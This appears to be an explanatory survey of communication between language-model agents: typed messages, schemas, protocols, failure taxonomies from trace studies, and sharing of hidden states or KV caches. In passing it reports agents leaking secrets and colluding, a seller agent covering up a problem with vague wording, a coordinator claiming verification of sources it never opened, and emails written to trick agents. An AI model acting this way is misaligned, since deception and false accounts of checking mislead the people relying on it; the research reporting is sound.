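# How language-model agents exchange typed messages and shared representations, and how their understanding is kept aligned

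## What agents pass to each other and what it takes to understand it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers turn such a model into an *agent* by running it in a loop with standing instructions, a memory and a set of tools, so that its output can change something outside the conversation, such as a file, a calendar or a bank balance. Many systems now contain several agents that divide up a job and coordinate by sending messages, which may be plain English, records with fixed fields or fragments of program code. The agent that reads a message often has different instructions and information from the agent that wrote it, and nothing guarantees that they interpret the message the same way.

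### Agents, harnesses and handoffs

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes text in an agreed format, usually JSON (a notation for records with named fields), that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary code reads this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's *context*, the text from which the model generates its next output. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) treats this access to tools as a key difference between an agent and a model by itself.

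That ordinary code is the *harness*, which engineers define in different ways. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agents, limits the harness to the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, separate from the event log and the sandbox where generated code runs. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) records a much looser usage, in which the harness is everything in an agent except the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes memory, validators and permission boundaries. For communication, the harness matters because it builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and controls which of them take effect. A payments agent's model can therefore only request a transfer, which the harness can block. A message from another agent reaches the model only as text in its context, alongside its own instructions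 and whatever else the harness has put there.

A *handoff* is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the term more narrowly, for a transfer of control of the conversation to a specialist. In the alternative arrangement, a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool and stays responsible for the reply. The wider sense is more useful because both arrangements raise the same problem of understanding. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes how a transfer works. If a support application has an agent named Refund Agent, for example, the model can transfer to it by calling a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. Developers can attach structured data to the transfer or filter the history that goes with it, so the receiving agent may start with the whole conversation, an edited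 version, or very little. Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source protocols and found that all those for agent-to-agent traffic support both free text and structured data.

### Why one job goes to several agents

Some reasons for splitting work among agents have little to do with AI. Departments automate separately and then discover that their work overlaps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and has to coordinate with the agents that provision computer access and set up payroll. Work may also be split to limit permissions. A shop may not want the agent that reads customers' emails, any of which could contain text written to trick it, to hold the credentials for the card processor. OpenAI advises starting with one agent and splitting only when the next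 part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy.

Models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up, though not on every task. A fresh agent starts with a short context but lacks whatever its predecessor's summary left out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off with a simple chain of steps, in which each step fails with a probability that rises with the amount of context and each handoff adds a fixed loss. In its example, an agent reconciles a ledger, and each transaction adds 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the context. A fresh agent fails on about 1 per cent of steps. An agent that keeps the full context fails on 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth, while one handoff adds a loss of about 2 per cent. Those figures are assumptions, but Anchan and Sen also measured the effect of context on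 failures and the handoff loss on a working ledger task with one model. They predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would overtake a single agent at ten steps, and found the chain ahead at 20, 50 and 100. They ran no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover remains untested.

However, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, according to June 2025 figures from Anthropic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) points out that comparisons favoring multi-agent systems rarely control for this difference. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found that multi-agent systems scored on average 3.2 percentage points below a single agent answering once, and 4.2 points below a single agent with several attempts or a matched budget.

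*PACE* also contains a result about when a message can help at all. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the material every agent receives, and $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the material that each agent receives alone. Suppose the private material carries no information about the answer beyond what the shared material already carries:

$$I(Y; X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

When agents all start from the same prompt, their messages cannot add information, however long the exchange, because the agents compute every message from that prompt. This result describes an ideal reader; a real model may still benefit from the extra computation that a discussion involves. Messages can add information only where the agents hold different evidence, and even then the agents have to disclose it and interpret it correctly, which is difficult. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent only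 part of the evidence for a multiple-choice task, a debate with real messages did worse than one with messages whose content did not match the question, and worse than guessing among the four options. The experiment tested one open-weight model on one kind of task, so it does not establish a general pattern.

### One instruction in three forms

Take a shop with two agents. The planning agent corresponds with customers and has the returns policy in its context. The payments agent has access to the card records and can issue refunds. The planning agent sends this:

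> Refund the Lee order, at most 50 dollars, only if the item is unopened.

The same instruction can take the form of a small record:

```
{ "action": "refund",
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "max_amount": 50,
  "currency": "USD",
  "condition": "item_unopened" }
```

Or it can be a tree with three levels:

```
only-if
├─ unopened
│  └─ item in order A-1042
└─ refund
   ├─ order A-1042
   └─ at most 50 USD
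```

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the kind of value, or *type*, each may hold. A schema for this record might require `action` to be one of `refund`, `exchange` or `decline`, `max_amount` to be a number no smaller than zero, and `condition` to come from a fixed list. A *typed message* must fit a schema before the harness accepts it. Constrained decoding also blocks every token that would break the schema while the model is writing. An agent filling in the record has to decide which order is "the Lee order", which the sentence leaves open, but the record still doesn't specify whether the 50 dollars include postage.

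The tree is a small *abstract syntax tree* (AST), which shows how the parts of an instruction govern one another and leaves out the punctuation and layout of the written form. Its `only-if` node joins the condition to the action it restricts, whereas in the record the condition is just one of five fields, and the receiver knows only by convention that it restricts the refund.

Such a tree could also serve as an *intermediate representation*, or IR, a common form that software translates several source languages into and then converts to several target formats. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, use IRs partly because they reduce the number of translators needed. If planning agents write in English, Korean and Spanish, and three card processors each need their own command format, a common form takes six translators, three in and three out, instead of the nine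 needed to translate each language directly into each format.

A *protocol* is a rule stating which messages or actions may follow which, and who may send them. It determines when the refund instruction may be sent, which the record and the tree do not. For example, the protocol might let the planning agent send one refund instruction after the warehouse reports on the returned item, and require the payments agent to answer with a receipt or a refusal. A session type expresses such a rule as a type, so that software can check whether a participant follows it. In networking, "protocol" has a broader meaning. Sander and colleagues use it for the format, sequence and meaning of messages together, and published standards such as MCP and A2A are protocols in that sense.

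### Five levels of agreement

Suppose the network has delivered the instruction. Five more things can go right or wrong.

1. The message parses, meaning that the receiving code can break it into its parts. A failure: the planning agent reaches its output limit in mid-record, the closing brace never arrives, and the parser rejects the lot.
2. It fits the schema. A failure: the record is complete, but `max_amount` contains the word "fifty" where the schema requires a number.
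3. It arrives at a permitted moment. A failure: a connection times out, the harness sends the instruction again, and the second copy, flawless in form, arrives after the payments agent has already paid. Lee gets two refunds.
4. Its terms denote the same things for both agents. A failure: Lee broke the seal, looked at the headphones and put them back. For the planning agent "unopened" means that the seal is intact. The payments agent reads it as "unused", finds no sign of use and pays.
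5. The resulting action is the one the sender wanted, which is shorthand for what the sender's own instructions call for. A failure: the order cost 120 dollars, and the payments agent refunds 50 of them. The two agents agree about the order, the sum and the state of the box. But the shop had meant the 50 dollars as a cut-off, with anything dearer going to a member of staff.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and a failure does not always cause another at the level above. A language model that receives the truncated record may well interpret it correctly despite the missing brace. If Lee's headphones are both unopened and unused, the payments agent will issue the right refund even though it misread "unopened". A test that checks only the outcome will pass, leaving the misreading uncorrected for the next customer.

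Divisions of this kind are older than language-model agents. ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT)*, a standard for connected devices, separates transport, syntactic, semantic, behavioural and policy interoperability. Behavioural interoperability, which means that interactions produce the expected outcomes, is close to the fifth level above. For agents, *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses three layers: communication, syntax and semantics. In its example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield can arrive intact and fit its schema without specifying whether the city is in Illinois or Massachusetts. The paper compares 18 agent protocols and finds solid support for delivery and format but, with a few exceptions, little provision for clarifying such ambiguities. The comparison rests mainly on specifications, so an application built on one of these protocols may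 well ask for clarification anyway.

The finer division into five levels helps when someone has to check a message. A *deterministic verifier* is ordinary code that tests a message or decision against stated conditions and always returns the same result for the same input. It can settle the first three levels once somebody has written down the format, the schema and the protocol. At the fourth and fifth, it can test only the parts of the meaning that somebody has stated as conditions, for example that the warehouse record lists the seal as intact. Fu and colleagues likewise say that human intent is not itself code, although code can express and check selected aspects of it. Developers also use an *LLM checker*, a language model asked to judge whether a message or decision is correct. It can consider things that nobody wrote down, but it too may read "unopened" as "unused".

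### What semantic alignment requires

Two agents are in *semantic alignment* on a message when they draw the same consequences from it. (Alignment with human values is a different subject.) For the refund, both would have the shop pay and refuse in the same cases and stop at the same amount. The cut-off misunderstanding is as much a failure of semantic alignment as the misunderstanding of "unused", although no single word caused it. If an agent draws the right consequences but carries them out badly, the failure is only at the fifth level.

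This definition leaves out what happens inside the models. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need only low disagreement about shared events that both can observe, not identical internal representations. They show two agents the same event, ask each whether a term applies, and count a contradiction when one says yes and the other says no. For the term "unopened", the events would be returned parcels, such as a sealed box, a box with torn film, or a box that customs officers cut open and taped shut. If the two agents classify all such parcels the same way, differences in their internal workings do not affect any refund.

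Even two agents built from the same model can interpret a message differently because of fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), different instructions or separate updates. Schoenegger and colleagues describe a policy agent that tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". One agent applies the phrase to any concern and the other only to severe ones, so the system flags too much or misses real threats without any error appearing. Agents can also stop agreeing through *semantic drift*, a change in how they interpret a message or term. This can happen over time, as when a developer updates one of two models, or along a chain of handoffs, as when "unopened" becomes "unused" in one summary and "in good condition" in the next.

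### Five views of what agents need

People disagree about how to secure this kind of agreement. Some think agents need no designed format, because capable models can interpret plain language, fill in what it omits and ask when in doubt. Advocates of typed messages reply that a harness should be able to reject a malformed instruction before anything acts on it. Others want agents to share a syntax tree or another intermediate representation, so that the structure of an instruction, such as which action a condition restricts, is preserved when one agent passes it to another. A fourth group puts the order of messages first and wants a protocol that rules out the second refund even if the request is well-formed. A fifth group thinks that no format can establish shared meaning, and that somebody has to test it from outside by giving both agents the same cases and comparing what they do.

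## How communication between agents fails

Each of the five views includes an assumption about what usually goes wrong. Researchers can test these assumptions by reading *traces*, the step-by-step records of what each agent wrote, which tools it called and what those tools returned. Three groups have collected many traces and sorted the failures into named types. They studied quite different systems, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

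### Three collections of traces

Much later work starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) counts 1,642 annotated traces in MAST's public data, drawn from seven frameworks, which are ready-made kits for assembling agents. Two of them, MetaGPT and ChatDev, organize agents like the staff of a small software company. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the labels to many more traces.

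MAST sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups. Five concern system design: agents violate the task's requirements, step outside their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history, or do not know when to stop. Six concern misalignment between agents, who restart the conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore another agent's input, or act against their own stated reasoning. The other three concern verification, where agents stop too early, check too little, or check wrongly. Misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of the observed failures. That group's name is too narrow, because an agent can act against its own reasoning without misunderstanding another agent.

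Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied only debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and short programs, on open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of the 3,543 runs that ended in a wrong answer, they analysed the 3,211 that had gone beyond one round. They sorted the failures into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. One debate can have several labels. Recovery or correction failed in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates, and consensus or decision failed in 83.4 per cent.

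A debate that ends on a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it, so the 94.9 per cent figure is not very surprising. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended on a correct answer, and comparing the two sets is more informative.

| Error | Successful debates with it | Failed debates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
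| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

The comparison leaves out coding tasks and adjusts for the mix of datasets, which is presumably why the consensus figure is higher here. Agents in both groups made reasoning mistakes equally often, but the successful groups recovered from them more often. The model that labelled the successful debates was not given their outcomes. If the failed debates kept their original labels, which were based on summaries of what had gone wrong, part of the gap may come from the labelling. Labelling is unlikely to explain all of it, because the rates for reasoning and evidence match so closely.

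Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different *principals*, the people or organisations they represent. Each agent runs in a sealed container with its own files, credentials and tools, and only messages pass between containers. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work and customer records to auctions and contract negotiations, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They identified twenty failure modes in four categories: finding other agents and delegating to them, keeping facts and records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct, which includes leaking secrets and colluding. They claim only that these failures occur and don't report how often each one does. Because they had logs from every container, they could look up where a document was when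 an agent reported it missing.

### Information that drops out on the way

An agent can obtain the right information and then fail to pass it on. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a coordinator processing an exceptional discount asked the legal specialist whether a review existed. It received a complete record showing approval, with price protection for at most 12 months and a 7 per cent cap on renewals. The coordinator never sent this record to the agent in charge of the customer database, and the final entry lacked the evidence and the limits. In the refund example, the same failure would be leaving out "only if the item is unopened" when instructing the payments agent.

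Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how far an advertisement drifts from the product report it is based on when three agents work in sequence. An R&D engineer agent interpreted the report, an advertising designer wrote copy from that interpretation alone, and a product manager polished the copy without seeing the report or the interpretation. GPT-5 then compared the advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (full agreement with the facts) to 10 (fabrication). Scores of 4 to 6 meant that the advertisement omitted important restrictions, for example by calling a watch "beach-ready" when its waterproofing was only good for pools.

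Across five reports, with three runs each, average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Huang and colleagues coded 61 changes of meaning, of which 32 were omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. However, they did not test a single agent writing the advertisement straight from the report, and such an agent might well have dropped the same restrictions. Advertisements usually leave out the small print, and nobody had told these agents to preserve it. The experiment therefore shows that meaning drifted in this pipeline, but not that the handoffs caused the drift.

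### Messages that arrive and change nothing

Sometimes an agent receives the information it needs but doesn't act on it. In a software-release scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped it anyway. The message could not stop the release because the release engineer had the authority to ship.

Replies can also come too late. A lead agent preparing a memorandum on market shares wrote to two of its three specialists, and the specialists then started writing to one another. The lead filed the memorandum while the technical specialist, which held the key expert report, was still trying to deliver an assessment. The larger the team, the more often the lead filed before a reply had arrived.

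Agents in a debate ignore corrections more often after they have agreed too early. Pitre and colleagues found that agents went on to ignore a correction in 16.5 per cent of debates with a premature consensus, about 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without a premature consensus. They caution that the order of events does not establish that the early agreement caused agents to ignore corrections.

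### Words with two readings and assumptions nobody states

In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' traces, a buyer and a seller disputed a refund for a $428 order before a third agent, which ran the marketplace's escrow service and held the money. The buyer reported that the carrier had delivered the parcel to the wrong address. The seller replied that the parcel had arrived and that its "Destination ZIP matches the listing". The escrow agent noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers, and it refused to pay the seller. It also refused the refund, saying that the seller's ZIP code matched the shipping address on the order, but the seller's record listed 10001 and the order listed 94110.

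Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this as a contradiction that an agent detected and did not act on. The wording probably contributed too, because "the listing" does not necessarily mean the order's shipping address, and the escrow agent treated the two as the same without asking. The vague phrase suited the seller agent, which was covering up the problem.

Ishfaq and Melo describe a MetaGPT trace in which an unstated assumption caused a problem. A coding agent wrote an instruction for cron, a program that runs tasks on a schedule, and put a time in hours and minutes in the hour field, which accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent began checking whether the task ran on schedule, when it should have checked the field's format first. Neither agent had stated the assumption, so the other had nothing to dispute.

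Misreadings of this kind may be among the easier failures to repair if the agents keep exchanging messages. Pitre and colleagues found that debating agents recovered more easily from misread questions, mismatched interpretations and unsupported assumptions than from a wrong framing shared by the whole group. A payments agent that acts on a single instruction has no second round in which to correct a misreading.

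### Mistakes about what another agent knows

In an antitrust case, a lead agent filed a memorandum listing an expert report and a table of sales data as "Not reviewed because not provided". Two other agents in its directory had these documents, but the lead had contacted neither agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that whether a lead wrote to its peers depended mostly on the wording of the task. The lead asked for its peers' documents when the task named them, but otherwise it often asked nobody, even though it had the directory.

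Agents can also be wrong about their own abilities and pass the error on to other agents. In one run, only one agent had web access. When the sandbox blocked its built-in browsing tool, it told the other agents that it could not look anything up, although an ordinary shell command would have worked. The task failed. In another run, the agent with web access tried the shell and found the answer.

Ishfaq and Melo tried to isolate failures of this type, which psychologists would describe as failures of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. They took 242 traces with a MAST label for misalignment between agents and checked whether they could turn each into a clear question about another agent's state of mind, with an answer supported by the trace. They could do this for only 39. In one of these, a supervisor agent worked with account passwords, but the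 agent operating Spotify needed an access token instead. In an earlier trial of the method, the two researchers agreed on 17 of 18 traces.

Training a small model on the 39 questions barely changed its weights, and the model gave exactly the same answers to the test questions as before, so it is still unclear whether such training helps.

### Agreement without evidence

Agents can also agree too easily. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, reasoning errors were most common in the first round. Consensus errors increased in the second, after the agents had seen one another's answers. A majority that started out wrong stayed wrong in 40.6 per cent of all debates and recovered in 20.7 per cent. Correct minorities failed to win over the group in 13.5 per cent of debates and succeeded in only 5.8 per cent. On ethical questions, they failed in 28.8 per cent and succeeded in 1.9 per cent.

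Huang and colleagues gave ten agents a false news story to assess. Seven relied on popular and official-looking sources that supported the story, and three on specialist sources that corrected it. Another agent summarised the evidence and decided whether the story was true. After five rounds, it called the story true in six of ten runs.

Agreement is especially weak evidence when no agent rechecks the source. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, a coordinator praised the other agents for "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without having opened any of the four. The answer happened to be right. The study relied heavily on automated tagging, so the researchers may have missed an exception, but a habit of checking would have been hard to miss in 2,500 runs.

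False agreement is also the failure with the best evidence on early detection. Pitre and colleagues trained a classifier on 304 debates to predict whether an error would begin in the next round. It used only the pattern of answers, such as who disagreed, who changed position and how confident they were, and none of the text. For premature consensus, 60 per cent of its warnings were right, and it caught 69 per cent of cases. It was better at predicting that a group would fail to recover after an "unknown" answer, with 88 per cent of warnings right and 74 per cent of cases caught. For failed recovery after a disagreement, it was only 58 per cent accurate, while never warning would have been 55 per cent accurate. The method does not apply to the refund instruction, because a single handoff has no such pattern of answers.

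### What a format could have prevented

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, outcomes did not differ systematically between an agent-to-agent protocol and a direct relay. The content of the messages mattered more than how they were sent, and a format can constrain some of that content.

| Failure | What a format could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | An empty field for a required condition | A restriction that has no field, or a record the agent never sends |
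| Ambiguous terms | "Matches the listing" where the schema requires the ZIP code itself | A false ZIP code |
| Unstated assumptions | A time in hours and minutes where cron needs a whole hour | An assumption that the schema's designer shares |
| Ignored messages | A reply that does not refer to the request it answers | A reply that the receiver reads and disregards |
| Wrong beliefs about others | A directory entry that does not list the agent's documents | An agent that never opens the directory |
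| False agreement | A verdict with no source attached | A source that nobody has opened |

The cron error is the clearest case for a format, because a few lines of code could have rejected the value before any agent tested it. To prevent failures like the blocked package and the late reply, the harness should enforce a rule that nobody can ship despite a "BLOCK" or file while a request is open. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only where the mechanism forced it, for example through an automatic comparison that returned "FAIL" when numbers differed.

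A message field can itself introduce ambiguity. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent established that the attacker had used the machine vpn-gw-2, but the lead agent had isolated vpn-gw-1 and refused to change course. The analyst's final report named vpn-gw-2 in its text but listed vpn-gw-1 in the field `contained_host`. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as an error. But the field's name doesn't make clear whether it should hold the machine that the lead isolated or the one that needed isolating, and either value would have passed schema validation.

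### Whether the labels describe causes

Labels such as "premature consensus" may only describe what a failed run looks like. The use of language models to assign many of them is less of a concern. Pitre and colleagues had annotators describe the errors in 200 failed debates before showing them the taxonomy, and 93.4 per cent of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels. The automatic labels also matched the annotators' settled judgement well, with an F1 score of 0.84 (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels, where 1 is perfect).

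An accurate description of a failure may cover only its symptoms, and Ishfaq and Melo's work on the MAST traces gives some support to sceptics who suspect that apparent communication failures have other causes. In one ChatDev trace, a programmer agent appeared to ignore a requirement for a command-line program, but it may have been following a framework setting that called for a graphical interface. They judged all 13 of the ChatDev traces they examined too ambiguous to use, often because of this setting. Many traces from CodeLlama, an older model, consisted largely of repeated prompts and circular exchanges, which suggests a weak model more than a misunderstanding. They had also set aside 258 traces in which the supposed partner was a program that only executed code. However, their criteria were strict because they wanted clean test questions, so a trace they rejected may still contain a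 real breakdown in communication.

MAST's failure modes also do not fit every case. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three logged cases with MAST, and one, in which the agents' estimates settled on a midpoint, matches no single mode.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence of causes. Huang and colleagues ran a chain of five medical agents in which the second proposed the correct treatment and the third, a "senior clinician" with built-in biases, proposed a worse one. When the prompts included no comment on the clinician's standing, the chain chose the correct treatment in all ten runs. When the prompts described the clinician to the last two agents as highly experienced, the chain chose the worse treatment in all ten, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities may be wrong.

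Pitre and colleagues made similar comparisons for debates. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Giving the agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent and made premature consensus rarer. On those questions, the bigger problem was that the agents had too little evidence to discuss. A developer who treated premature consensus as the cause and reorganised the debate would have missed this.

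## The view that agents need no designed format

A few lines of code could have prevented the cron error, but someone would have had to write them, along with similar code for every other field that agents might exchange. Two groups of researchers think this work is unnecessary. One argues that plain language is already a common medium, because a language model can convert it into whatever form the next program requires. The other sees language itself as the obstacle and wants agents to exchange the numbers inside their models instead.

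### Language models as universal adapters

Connecting two pieces of software has usually meant writing an adapter, a program that converts one system's data into the form the other expects. Each new service needs another adapter, and a change to a service can break the adapters already written for it. Companies with many users also have a commercial reason to make connections difficult, since customers who can't take their data elsewhere tend to stay. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that language-model agents weaken both barriers.

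Their argument depends on two abilities. A model can read the descriptions of two data formats, match their fields and write code to convert one into the other. If a service has no programming interface, an agent can also use its website as a person would, by reading pages, filling in forms and clicking buttons. A company therefore gains little by closing its programming interface, because it can't close its website without losing its customers. Marro and Torr expect that any two digital services will be able to exchange data through adapters that models build on demand. Suppose the shop's card processor calls the refund limit `amt` and counts in cents. The payments agent could read the processor's documentation and convert "at most 50 dollars" into 5,000, even though nobody had designed a shared format.

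On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, agents' success rate rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to the human rate of 78.24 per cent. Marro and Torr acknowledge that an agent may invent a correspondence between two fields or drop an important field, which corrupts data without any visible error. Because agents can reuse the conversion code, one wrong guess about whether an amount is in cents or dollars could affect every later refund.

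They also concede that a format's description often leaves out the business rules behind it, and suggest that companies attach plain-text explanations or provide a model that answers questions about their data. In response to those who want formally defined shared vocabularies, they argue that standards take years and few people have the expertise, so agents should use existing vocabularies where they can and rely on models elsewhere. This is a weaker claim than the name "universal adapter" suggests, since formats remain useful even if people no longer all have to agree on the same one in advance.

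### Agora, or agreeing on a format when it pays

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, Agora, that tried to combine plain language with formats that the agents design themselves. Plain language can express almost any request, but both sides have to run a model to write and read it. Ordinary code takes far less computation, but a programmer has to write it for each kind of request. Agora therefore lets agents start in plain language and switch to code for requests they make often.

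When agents switch, they rely on a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of the messages in one kind of exchange and the meaning of each field. Agents identify the document by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so no central body has to assign names. In the first demonstration, an agent for a London tour company needed forecasts from a weather agent:

1. The tour agent asks for a forecast in plain language. The weather agent's model interprets the question, queries a database and writes a reply.
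2. After several such exchanges, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol document. It finds none and proposes one.
3. The two models negotiate. They settle on a request with a location and a date, and a reply with the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
4. Each model writes code to handle its own side.
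5. From then on, the tour agent sends the request with the document's hash and at least one address for downloading it. The weather agent recognises the hash and runs its code without calling the model.
6. If the code fails, the agents return to plain language.

Negotiating the protocol and writing the code cost 0.043 dollars, while a plain-language exchange cost 0.020 dollars on average, so the protocol had recovered its cost by the third use. In a larger trial, 85 assistant agents made 1,000 requests to 15 agents offering services such as taxis and hotel rooms. The requests cost 36.23 dollars in plain language and 7.67 dollars with Agora. Plain-language messages still made up 54 per cent of the cost with Agora, while checking whether existing protocols were suitable made up 22 per cent, writing code 17 per cent and negotiation only 6 per cent.

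These are 2024 prices for GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The fivefold saving also depended on repetition, because an assistant started negotiating only after five exchanges of the same kind with the same service.

The figures measure cost. Testing whether agents preserve meaning better in plain language or in JSON would require a separate experiment. A matching hash proves that both agents have the same document, but they may still interpret it differently. The weather protocol has no value for fog, and its location field accepts any text, so a request for Springfield is still ambiguous. If a model misreads the document when writing its code, the code will repeat the error in every later exchange.

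Agora also gives some support to the case for typed messages, because its agents adopt fixed fields once the traffic justifies them, but its premise is that people don't have to design those fields beforehand. Yuan and colleagues class it as a meta-protocol, a set of rules by which agents create more specific protocols. Marro and Torr now discuss two prominent standards that companies designed in advance, MCP and A2A, and they want agents to be able to translate between the two. Agora's assumption that a description is enough is still under study. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Emilov (2026) asks whether agents can implement and evolve a shared protocol from its description alone.

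### Why text might be the wrong medium

The second group objects to plain language and JSON because both are text. A language model's internal state at any moment can be written as a long list of numbers, $h$. When the model writes a message $l$, it applies a function $l = f(h)$ that turns many different states into the same words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that the receiver can never fully recover the sender's state, and that the errors accumulate from one message to the next. For example, a planning agent might write "unopened" after checking that the policy requires an intact seal, or without having considered the seal at all, and the payments agent would receive the same word in both cases.

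In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 works on the subject, Liu (2026) gives a rough estimate of the loss. One token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas a single hidden state, a list of numbers inside the model, can hold more than 40,000. But Liu adds that a message can contain many tokens and that a larger representation may be no more useful. Semantic alignment only requires the payments agent to pay and refuse in the right cases, and a few more words about the seal might be enough for that.

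### How agents can share internal states

When a model reads a text, it first converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A stack of layers then revises each list based on the tokens before it, and the output of a layer is called a *hidden state*. Within each layer, the model also computes a *key* and a *value* for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they draw from it. The model stores the keys and values in a *KV cache* so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

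Each of these can serve as a message, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes several ways to do this. CIPHER sends an average of the embeddings for all possible next tokens, and AC inserts the hidden state of the sender's last token into the receiver. Other methods send the KV cache for every layer, while the paper's own system sends the cache for one layer to reduce data transfer.

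*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. Each of the other agents takes the hidden state from its final layer, uses a matrix to convert it into something resembling an ordinary embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input, up to 80 times. The agent's KV cache then covers both its prompt and these unwritten steps. The next agent places that cache in front of its own, layer by layer, and continues as if it had processed the material itself. On nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, produced 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens than text-based agents and ran about four times as fast.

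Whether sending a cache saves time in practice depends partly on the connection. According to Liu, a cache is faster only if

$$T_{\text{text}} > \frac{S}{B} + T_{\text{other}},$$

where $T_{\text{text}}$ is the time that the agents would have spent writing and reading text, $S$ is the size of the cache and $B$ the speed of the connection. $T_{\text{other}}$ covers setting up the transfer, converting the cache and inserting it into the receiver. Two agents on one chip may gain a lot. Agents in different data centres, exchanging one short instruction about a refund, would probably lose.

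### What two models need in common

LatentMAS needs no extra training because all its agents run the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of a model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a conversion. Different models may have different numbers of layers, differently sized lists or different ways of splitting text into tokens. Even when the sizes match, direct sharing may fail because the same position in two lists may encode different features.

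Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a small network, the *fuser*, to join two such models. Both models read the same question. The software matches their tokens by comparing the text that each token stands for, and it matches their layers from the last one backwards. For layer $n$ of the receiver, the fuser $F_n$ combines the receiver's cache $C_n$ with the cache $C^S_{G(n)}$ from the corresponding layer of the sender, and adds the result to what the receiver already had:

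$$C^F_n = C_n + F_n\left(C_n,\, C^S_{G(n)}\right).$$

A learned gate decides for each layer whether to use the sender's contribution. Training uses 500,000 general examples and changes only the fuser, not the two models. Replacing the receiver's cache outright, instead of adding to it, gave an average accuracy of 20.7 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 47.95 per cent for the full method.

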